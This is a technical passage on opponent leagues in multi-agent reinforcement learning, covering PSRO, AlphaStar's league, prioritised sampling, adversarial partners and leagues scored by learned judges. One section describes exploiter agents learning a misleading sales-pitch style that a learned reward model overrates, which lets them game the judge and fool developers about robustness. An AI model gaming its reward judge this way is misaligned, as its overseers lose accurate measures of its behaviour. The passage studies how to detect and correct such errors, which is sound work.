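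However, the newest version still plays a single move, and an opponent that knows the move can beat it every time. Only the mixture is hard to exploit, so a developer who releases just the last checkpoint may lose the benefit.

### How much the opponents change

Suppose the program picks each opponent from 20 checkpoints with equal probability, and then adds a 21st. It now picks the new checkpoint 1/21 of the time and otherwise picks from the original 20 as before. If the learner stays the same, the frequency of any kind of episode can change by at most 1/21, or about 4.8 percentage points. In plain self-play, the opponent could change completely in one step.

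The KL divergence shrinks in the same proportion. If episodes with the new checkpoint are 40 nats from episodes with the old mixture, adding the checkpoint moves the mixture by at most 40/21, or about 1.9 nats. These changes still add up, and after another 19 checkpoints half of the opponents will be new.

Neither limit applies to the learner, which trains continuously and can adopt a new tactic in every episode between checkpoints. Its frozen opponents may respond to these tactics in ways they never have before. A population therefore slows only the part of the shift that comes from new opponents, and developers still need a KL penalty or some other limit on the learner.

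### Choosing the mixture from results

Fictitious play gives every earlier version the same weight, including hopeless ones. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, can set the weights according to how the stored policies perform against one another. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) divides each round into three phases:

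1. **Complete.** The program plays every untested combination of stored policies and records the average scores in a table.
2. **Solve.** A "meta-solver" uses the table to calculate a probability for each stored policy.
3. **Expand.** Each player trains a new policy against the other players' mixtures, and the program adds it to that player's set.

Each player trains while the others' policies stay fixed, so developers can use any single-agent learning algorithm. The meta-solver determines how much the opponents change between rounds. Putting all the weight on the newest policy reproduces the rock-paper-scissors cycle. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) notes that PSRO also includes fictitious play, which uses equal weights, and the older double oracle method, which uses a Nash equilibrium of the table.

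In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper, then scissors. With these three policies it reaches the equilibrium of the full table, which plays each move a third of the time and which no new policy can beat. Fictitious play is still slightly off after 30 policies. But double oracle's mixture jumps from all rock to all paper and then to equal thirds. The 1/21 limit comes from weighting policies equally, so it doesn't apply when the weights are chosen freely.

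PSRO also needs a lot of computing because it plays test games for each combination of policies. Two players with ten policies each have 100 pairings, and giving each player one more policy adds 21. With five players, the same step raises the number of combinations from 100,000 to 161,051. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) reports that these games take more computing than any other part of the method. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, the guarantees for the usual form of PSRO don't hold beyond two-player zero-sum games, so they don't cover most bargaining.

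### The AlphaStar league

The best-known opponent population comes from AlphaStar, which DeepMind built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the population in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* as a league whose members have different training roles. Twelve agents learned at once, four for each of the game's three races. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

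| Role | Number | Training opponents | Restarts from its starting network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and past league members | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their past versions while it is losing badly | Each time it adds a copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past league members | 25% of the times it adds a copy |

The main agents, which were the ones meant for release, spent 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against all past members of the league. The other 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. When no such opponents existed, the main agents used those games for self-play.

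A main exploiter trains only to beat the current main agents. Once it wins more than 70% of its games against all three, or reaches a time limit, the program adds a frozen copy to the league. The exploiter then restarts training, which encourages it to find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no league member can handle. Both kinds of exploiter can rely on a trick that a competent opponent would easily punish, because their purpose is to expose weaknesses that the main agents can learn to fix.

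Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 league members. Nine of the 12 learners were exploiters, and each learner used the same number of chips, so three quarters of the chips trained exploiters.

Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of each role in smaller experiments on one map with one race. The last column shows relative population performance, a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation.

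| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The 284-point gap between the top and bottom rows means that the stronger agents would win about 84% of games against the weaker ones, by the standard Elo formula. The gain in the league's robustness is more striking, since a league of only main agents was very easy to exploit.

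Another experiment, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. To measure forgetting, the researchers recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1273 | 70% |
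| Half self-play, half hardest first | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced agents nearly as strong as those from the best mixture, but they often lost to some earlier version of themselves. Agents that played all past versions equally often forgot less but learned slowly, because they spent many games on opponents they already beat. Agents trained on the half-and-half mixture learned as fast as those trained by self-play, without forgetting how to beat earlier versions.

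Human data, as well as the league, steadied AlphaStar. Every agent began by imitating human games, and a KL penalty kept it close to human play throughout. Vinyals and colleagues found this use of human data critical to good performance.

### Playing the hardest opponents more often

The "hardest first" rule in the table is prioritised fictitious self-play. The program gives each stored opponent the weight

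(1 − w)^p

where w is the learner's win rate against that opponent, and divides by the total to get a probability. A higher p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. AlphaStar's main exploiters and struggling main agents used w(1 − w) instead, which favours opponents of about their own strength. Here are the shares for three opponents with p = 2:

| Win rate against the opponent | (1 − w)² | Share of games | Share under w(1 − w) |
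|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

Prioritising matters most when very few league members have a strategy that beats the learner. In a league of 900, equal sampling would give one such opponent about 0.1% of the games. If the learner wins 20% of its games against that opponent and 90% against everyone else, the prioritising rule gives that opponent 6.6% of the games.

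The disadvantage is that the mix of opponents can change much faster. Suppose a learner beats each of 20 checkpoints 90% of the time, and the program adds a 21st that it beats only 20% of the time. With p = 2, the new checkpoint gets 0.64/(0.64 + 20 × 0.01), or 76% of the games, compared with 4.8% under equal sampling. Its share falls back to 4.8% once the learner beats it 90% of the time too. Developers who want both steady opponents and practice against hard ones could use prioritised sampling for a fixed share of games and equal sampling for the rest. With a 20% share for prioritised sampling, the new checkpoint would get at most 20% + 80%/21, or about 24%.

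### How exploitable the finished agents are

AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. But they played under anonymous accounts, so people had little chance to study them and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these matches don't directly measure how exploitable the agents would be under repeated play.

Within the league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. It could also mean that the exploiters weren't good enough at finding the remaining weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports the second explanation. Its exploiters train towards specified goals, and they were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. The failure of a league's own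 exploiters therefore doesn't prove that an agent is safe from exploitation, and a developer should test it against new opponents trained differently.

### Recent populations in racing and poker

Recent systems use simpler populations than AlphaStar's. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones to race one another at up to 22 metres per second. Only one agent learned at a time. Its opponents came from its own past checkpoints with 75% probability and otherwise from 20 fixed policies. Four of the fixed policies had learned to fly fast without seeing any opponents, and sixteen were snapshots of four agents that had trained together.

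The program saved about 55 checkpoints during training and favoured recent ones, choosing checkpoint number k with probability proportional to k^0.9. By the end, the newest checkpoint made up about 3.4% of the draws from this history, compared with 1.8% under equal sampling. Adding the newest checkpoint therefore changed the distribution from which any one opponent was drawn by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

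The sixteen snapshots came from agents that had adapted to one another. They avoided nearly all collisions when racing their training partners. When each agent raced copies of itself, race completion (the average fraction of the course flown before a crash) fell to about 60%. Agents trained on their own past checkpoints, with or without the 20 fixed policies, completed about 90% in four-drone races against copies of themselves. The fixed policies helped in races with more drones, and agents trained with them still completed 56% with eight.

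Geles and colleagues also ran 64,000 simulated races between agents from five training methods, and the agents trained with the mixed population had the highest completion rate. The test somewhat favoured these agents because it included the same kinds of agents as their 20 fixed opponents. Races against a human champion better test how the agents handle unfamiliar opponents. The drones completed all five of their one-against-one races, but five is a small sample.

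In poker, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, wanted an agent that plays soundly against strong opponents and also takes advantage of weak ones. They drew opponents from three pools:

- **A league of the strongest checkpoints.** A new checkpoint enters only if its Elo rating is higher than that of the weakest member, which it replaces.
- **Weak policies written by hand.** These have typical human faults, such as betting too aggressively or too cautiously.
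- **A buffer of past checkpoints.** These supply errors that the designers didn't think of.

A league that keeps only its strongest members removes the weak play that AlphaExploitem needs to learn from. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified form of poker, AlphaExploitem, which also trains against extra pools of opponents, won about 1.0 big blind (the standard betting unit) per hand from weak opponents, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only with the league. Part of the gain comes from a network that reads previous hands against the same opponent, and hiding those hands cut AlphaExploitem's winnings by about half.

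### When an adversarial partner only sabotages

Exploiters work in zero-sum games because the surest way to hurt an opponent is to play well. But in a cooperative game, an exploiter can hurt its partner by refusing to cooperate. Suppose two cooks share a reward of 1 if they walk around the kitchen in the same direction and 0 if they get in each other's way. One of them, the adversary, can also block the plates, which gives both cooks −1. If developers train the adversary to minimise the other cook's score, it will always block the plates. The other cook then scores −1 whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

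Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use a game much like this one to explain their remedy. They require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner:

minimise U(π, α) over α, such that α is a best response to some π′

Here π is the policy under test, α is the adversary's policy and U is the tested agent's reward. The rule excludes blocking the plates, because walking in a partner's direction always scores more. It allows walking anticlockwise, because that is the best response to an anticlockwise partner. An anticlockwise adversary also exposes a real weakness in a cook that always goes clockwise. A cook that chooses its direction at random would average 0.5 points with any partner the rule allows, and a cook that watches its partner before choosing could do better.

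Searching directly for policies that satisfy the rule is difficult, so rational policy gradient gives the adversary a separate practice partner, called a manipulator. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary practises with the manipulator and updates its policy to earn more reward for itself.
2. The program pairs the updated adversary with the agent under test and measures that agent's reward.
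3. The program changes the manipulator so that practising with it will teach the adversary habits that lower the tested agent's reward.

In the kitchen, the manipulator would learn to walk anticlockwise. The adversary would copy it to earn points and then collide with the cook, who walks clockwise. The adversary itself never earns anything for doing harm. Developers discard the manipulator after training.

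In a small Overcooked kitchen, this method found an adversary that reduced a self-play agent's score from 240 to 4.6. The agent had learned to expect its partner to move clockwise around the kitchen, and the adversary went the other way. Earlier methods for finding incompatible partners also produced scores near zero in this kitchen, but their agents did it by standing in front of the plates.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether training with such partners makes agents more robust. In a game where two agents earn rewards for collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position, a self-play agent scored 0.98 with its usual partner. One attack that obeyed the rule reduced this only to 0.96. Another, which searched for a partner that a different agent could do well with but this one couldn't, reduced it to 0.16. A developer who had tried only the first attack would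 have considered the agent robust. An agent trained against partners of the second kind scored 0.93 in training and 0.84 under the second attack.

The rule may be too permissive for bargaining. It allows a seller to refuse every offer, which ruins the buyer's results, because refusing is a best response to a buyer who always offers less than the goods are worth to the seller. Lauffer and colleagues also give the adversary a little ordinary practice with the agents it will later face, which should discourage it from refusing those agents' good offers. However, they didn't test the method on negotiation.

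### Difficulty estimates that depend on the opponent

Some training programs choose the environment as well as the opponent, and their estimates of difficulty can become outdated too. A common measure of difficulty is regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the learner's score. The program stores environments with high regret and trains on them again. In self-play, the stored regret value soon becomes inaccurate because the opponent it was measured against has changed.

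*MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) solves this problem with a population of opponents, which are frozen copies of the learner. It keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each opponent, so a regret estimate always refers to the same opponent, even as new ones join the population.

Keeping a separate list for each opponent also helps to find difficult combinations of environment and opponent. In one of the paper's examples, the hardest combination includes neither the environment nor the opponent with the highest average regret. Choosing each by its average gives a combination with a regret of 0.4, although another has a regret of 0.6. MAESTRO chooses the opponent whose list contains the highest regret, but gives all the others a minimum probability of being chosen so that the learner keeps practising against them.

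Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of existing methods for choosing environments and opponents. MAESTRO's agents did best in laser tag and car racing, on maps and tracks they hadn't trained on and against agents from the other methods. They compared complete systems, so the results don't show how much the separate lists contributed.

Freezing the opponent removes only one source of error in the estimates. If a learner's regret in a maze was 0.6 when the program last measured it, and the learner has since mastered the maze, the stored 0.6 is wrong even though the opponent is the same. MAESTRO therefore also uses the age of each estimate to choose which environments to replay.

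## Opponent leagues when the reward is learned

In the leagues described so far, the rules of the game determine who wins, but in sales or negotiation a learned judge has to decide. Its verdicts supply the reward and also determine which opponents an agent practises against, which new members join the league and how existing members rank. One error in the judge can therefore affect the whole league.

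### Exploiters that beat the judge

An exploiter trains only to win, so it will use the judge's errors if they are easier to find than its opponent's weaknesses. Suppose sellers compete by pitching the same product, and an exploiter learns a misleading style that the judge overrates. The main agent beats this exploiter 80% of the time when humans pick the winner, but 20% of the time when the judge does. The table shows the effect on AlphaStar's "hardest first" sampling rule, which weights each opponent by the square of one minus the main agent's win rate.

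| Opponent | True win rate | Judge's figure | Share of games with true rates | Share with judge's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 90% | 3% | 1% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 83% | 28% |
| Exploiter | 80% | 20% | 13% | 71% |

The main agent now plays 71% of its games against an opponent it already beats, and practises much less against its closest rival. Writing better pitches may not raise its judged win rate, but copying the misleading style probably will. Once it does, the judge will score the contest as even, and the developer may conclude that the main agent has learned to defend itself.

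The opposite error is harder to notice. If the third opponent wins 80% of its games but the judge's scores imply that it loses 90%, its share of the main agent's games falls from 71% to 4%, so the main agent hardly practises against its strongest opponent.

Developers can limit both errors with the mixture of prioritised and equal sampling described earlier. It limits the share of games played against one overrated opponent and guarantees some games against every other opponent.

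A league that uses most of its compute to train exploiters, as AlphaStar's did, may use much of it to find errors in the judge. An exploiter could find the same error again after each restart, because the main agent can't correct it by playing better.

This search is useful if developers collect what it finds. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a policy that learns to score high on one reward model and low on another. Suppose an honest pitch scores 6 on both, a difference of 0, while a misleading pitch scores 7 on the first and 3 on the second, a difference of 4. This training would favour the misleading pitch.

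In a synthetic test where a "gold" reward model measured true quality, the policy learned to produce unusual responses that scored high on the first reward model and low on the gold one. The researchers also had two large language models and four people compare responses. They counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when they reversed the order of the responses. The human annotators didn't know which method had produced each response.

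The experiment is close to training a judge exploiter, but it had no opponents. The method also can't find errors that both reward models share, and sometimes the second model will be wrong. People therefore still need to label what the exploiter finds.

Concentrating on one opponent can make new league members too specialized, even when scores are reliable. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new league members as programs for repeated rock-paper-scissors. When its prompt contained only the opponents with enough weight in the league's equilibrium, sometimes only one qualified, and the new program could be very good against that opponent but weak against the others. Including the top five opponents encouraged more general programs. In a league with a learned judge, the single opponent in the prompt might be one that wins only because the judge scores it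 incorrectly.

### Rescoring the win-rate table

A league of 20 members has 190 pairings. If the program plays 50 episodes for each, the win-rate table depends on 9,500 verdicts, and each win rate has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. When developers update the judge, all 9,500 verdicts are out of date, but many of the episodes are still usable.

| Stored episodes | After a judge update |
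|---|---|
| Both members are frozen | Rescore from storage |
| At least one member has learned since | Replay |
| The old judge's scores affected play, for example because an agent saw its score and tried again | Replay |
| The record lacks something the new judge needs, such as the product description | Add the missing information or replay |

Suppose three of the 20 members are still learning and the other 17 are frozen. The frozen members have 136 pairings among themselves, so the program can rescore 6,800 episodes from storage. The other 54 pairings include a learning member, and the program has to replay their 2,700 episodes.

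Rescoring takes a lot of computation if the judge is a large language model. Checking each pair of pitches in both orders doubles the calls to 19,000 per update, or 152,000 over eight updates. Developers could first rescore five episodes from each pairing, 950 in total. Each member appears in 95 of these, enough to show whether the new judge's verdicts differ greatly from the old judge's for any member. If they hardly differ, the full rescoring can wait.

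If the verdicts do change, developers should rescore the whole table before they use it again, because mixing verdicts from two judges can create false cycles. For example, suppose three sellers each use one fixed pitch. The old judge ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, and the new judge ranks them C, A, B. If the program has rescored only the contest between A and C, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An equilibrium calculated from this table gives each seller a third of the games, but under the new judge alone C would get them all.

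The direct evidence for rescoring comes from single agents. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) found that agents in simulated movement tasks learned better when stored samples were rescored with the current reward model than when they kept their original scores. Freezing the reward model partway through training consistently made the agent worse. These experiments had no league, so they didn't test how judgments from an older reward model affect the choice of opponents.

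Rescoring also can't bring back members that the league has deleted. If a league keeps only its highest-rated members, as AlphaExploitem's does, it may drop honest sellers because the judge overrates misleading pitches. Developers should therefore store every checkpoint, even after it leaves the league, so that they can readmit it if a better judge rates it highly. Each readmission to a 20-member league adds 20 pairings, or 1,000 episodes.

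### What a wider population asks of the judge

In plain self-play, the reward model has to score only one pairing at a time, but in a 20-member league it has to be accurate on 190 pairings. If people label 1,500 comparisons in a round, spread evenly, each pairing gets about eight.

Developers could instead concentrate labels on the pairings that unilateral coverage requires. If both sellers use the same policy at equilibrium, these 20 pairings match that policy against itself and against each of the 19 others. With 75 comparisons for each, the judge would have much better data on the pairings that matter most. Developers should still reserve some labels for the other pairings, as in the earlier plan for nine pairings.

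A league makes varied data easier to collect because it can supply the contests between honest and misleading sellers that self-play leaves out. It also gives the judge examples of behaviour that the newest agents have abandoned.

Developers can also train an adversary to supply examples that the judge gets wrong. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, did this for DuoGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text in English, French, German and Spanish. They started with labelled examples from public datasets and repeated four steps:

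1. A generator, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, writes eight new versions of each example in a chosen language.
2. The classifier labels the new versions, and the program compares its answers with the original example's label.
3. The program adds the versions that the classifier got wrong to the training set, then retrains the classifier from scratch on the whole set.
4. The generator learns to write more versions like those that fooled the classifier.

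The half-billion-parameter version of DuoGuard did well for its size, with an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English safety tests, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 3. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. DuoGuard's initial data included the training sets of two of these tests, which probably explains part of its lead. It beat LlamaGuard 3 by 16 points on each of those two, but did worse on two of the other four.

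Deng and colleagues saw substantial gains in French, German and Spanish after the first round. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the new examples from that round, and the extra data in the other languages may have contributed more to the gains than the adversary did. Before any generated text was added, including French examples had raised the F1 score on one French test from 51.3 to 65.2. To isolate the adversary's contribution, the researchers would need to compare the adversary with a generator that wrote the same amount in each language but didn't learn.

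Each new example keeps the label of the example it was rewritten from, so the generator can earn a reward even when the classifier is right. Suppose the generator rewrites a request for help with a burglary as a harmless question about how locks work. The classifier correctly marks the question as safe, but the inherited label is "harmful", so this counts as an error. The error rewards the generator and trains the classifier to flag a harmless question. R-Zero's question-writer could similarly be rewarded for writing questions with no valid answer. Deng and colleagues filter the generated data to reduce these problems, but in a league people would have to label at least some of the new episodes.

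The paper also proves that the generator and classifier converge to an equilibrium if the KL penalty on the generator is strong enough. The proof assumes that the inherited labels are correct and that both sides find exact best responses. The experiment had only one generator and no agent that trained on DuoGuard's verdicts, so it tested how an adversary can improve a judge, but not how a league behaves with that judge.

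### When preferences go in circles

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, there may be no single best pitch. In the earlier example, two thirds of customers prefer detailed pitches to short ones, two thirds prefer short to flattering, and two thirds prefer flattering to detailed. A seller that always uses one kind of pitch will therefore lose two thirds of its contests against a rival that uses the kind most customers prefer to it.

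A seller can avoid this by mixing its pitches. The minimax winner is the mixture that does best against its strongest rival. In a contest between two sellers, it wins at least half the time on average, whatever the rival does. Here it uses each kind of pitch a third of the time, which is also the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

Swamy and colleagues propose Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) to find this mixture. SPO keeps a queue of the agent's recent episodes, typically 10 to 100. It compares each new episode with every episode in the queue and uses the win rate as the reward. The new episode then replaces the oldest one. The table shows the win rate each kind of pitch would have against different queues.

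| Pitches in the queue | Detailed | Short | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| All detailed | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| All flattering | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| A third of each | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the agent has mostly been writing short pitches, it gets more reward by switching to detailed ones. As those fill the queue, flattering pitches become the best choice, and then short ones again. The reward for a given pitch keeps changing even though the customers' preferences don't. With a suitable learning algorithm, the average of the agent's policies over training converges to the minimax winner.

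In tests with three options and several mixtures of voters, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly. An agent trained on a reward model typically settled on a single option, even though the researchers kept updating the reward model. In another test, each finishing position of a four-legged robot lost to positions a little further round a circle. The robot's finishing position moved round the circle during training, so its average behaviour across checkpoints was right, although no single checkpoint's was.

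The practical version of SPO returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, but when preferences are cyclic, any checkpoint that favours one option will lose to another policy. Developers would do better to release several checkpoints and pick one at random for each episode, as with fictitious play.

SPO did about as well as the reward-model method, or better, on ordinary movement tasks where a known score determined the preferences. When the researchers reversed some preferences at random, it did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out such noise. All the preferences came from programs that the agent could query at any time, so the experiments didn't test SPO with a stale judge.

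The queue also works only if every episode has the same task, since comparing a pitch for a bicycle with a pitch for a watch reveals little about the seller. For language models, the program has to generate several answers to each prompt and compare those. Swamy and colleagues didn't test this method.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, apply a similar idea to language models, with past checkpoints as the opponents. In each round, the current model writes two answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the better one. The program then trains the next model so that, as nearly as possible,

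log(probability of better answer / probability of worse answer) = weighted sum of the same quantity for earlier models + a target

Suppose the two most recent models have log ratios of 0.4 and 0.2. With weights of one half each and a target of 0.5, the next model's log ratio should reach 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. That model would be about 2.2 times as likely to write the better answer as the worse one, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 times for the earlier models. Using several earlier models is meant to prevent sudden changes caused by one unusual checkpoint.

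The program uses these opponent checkpoints only to compute probabilities for the current model's answers. Unlike the members of an ordinary league, they don't write answers of their own. The judge therefore never has to compare answers from different generations, which makes its task easier but gives it less varied data.

The researchers trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for three rounds, so there were never more than a few checkpoints. They compared their method, MNPO, with several others, including INPO, from *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024). INPO also learns from choices between two answers, but its only opponents are the current model and the starting one. GPT-5-mini judged the results. The first two tests below are scored by win rate, and the third is scored out of 10.

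| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

The gain over INPO is clear only on Arena-Hard. The judge on that test also ranked the small trained model above GPT-5, which scored 41.4%, so its rankings may not be a good measure of overall quality. MNPO also had the best average on maths and coding, but its 0.8-point lead over the next method came from solving one problem, in a 30-problem competition, that none of the others solved.

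These results also provide little evidence about cyclic preferences. The reward model gave each answer a single score, so its choices between individual answers couldn't form a cycle, and it was never retrained. Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy converges to an equilibrium when all the players share one source of preferences. They also describe a version with several sources, but it has no such guarantee.

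### A procedure for leagues with a learned judge

Developers can combine these methods into one procedure, which they repeat each time they update the judge:

1. **Label the exploiters' episodes first.** These are the most likely to contain errors that the other agents will learn to copy.
2. **Admit a new member only if fresh labels confirm its wins.** People should label a random sample of its games against the current main agents, with the product description at hand to check for false claims.
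3. **Retrain the judge.** Developers add the new labels to the old comparisons, including the labels for rejected members.
4. **Rescore the win-rate table.** The program rescores games between frozen members from storage and replays the others.
5. **Resume training.** The program calculates each opponent's share of games from the new table.

If training resumes before the program has rescored the table, the main agent in the first example will still spend 71% of its games on the exploiter, even if the new judge no longer overrates misleading pitches.

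Each step has some evidence behind it, but none of the experiments in the table tested the whole procedure.

| Step | Closest test | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Label exploiters first | *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* found high-scoring responses of low quality | Opponents |
| Confirm wins | AlphaStar added exploiters that won more than 70% of their games | A learned judge |
| Retrain the judge | Wolf and colleagues retrained on one policy's answers, and Deng and colleagues on one adversary's | A league |
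| Rescore the table | Swamy and colleagues rescored one agent's stored samples | A win-rate table |
| Resume training | AlphaStar kept training as its league grew | A learned judge |

The admission test needs fewer labels than a test of the judge. Suppose developers want to admit exploiters with a true win rate of 70% and reject those with a rate of 50%. Under the formula used earlier to test a judge's agreement with people, 37 labels give an 80% chance of admitting the first kind and a 5% chance of admitting the second. An exploiter passes if raters label at least 24 of the 37 games as wins. The exploiter in the first example has a true win rate of 20%, so it would get about seven wins and almost certainly fail.

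Testing 20 candidates would take 740 labels, about half of a 1,500-label round. A league as large as AlphaStar's, with almost 900 members, would need about 33,000 labels, nearly three times the earlier example's whole budget of 12,000. Developers who rely on human labels will therefore need a much smaller league, or they could test only the exploiters and let routine checkpoints of the main agents join untested.

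A failed candidate is still useful because its games expose the judge's errors. Developers should store its policy and, after retraining the judge, have the policy play the main agents again. If the new judge still scores the policy as the winner of most of its games, developers should collect more labels for such games before resuming training. If most new exploiters fail the admission test, developers should stop training them until they have retrained the judge, since further exploiters would probably find the same errors.
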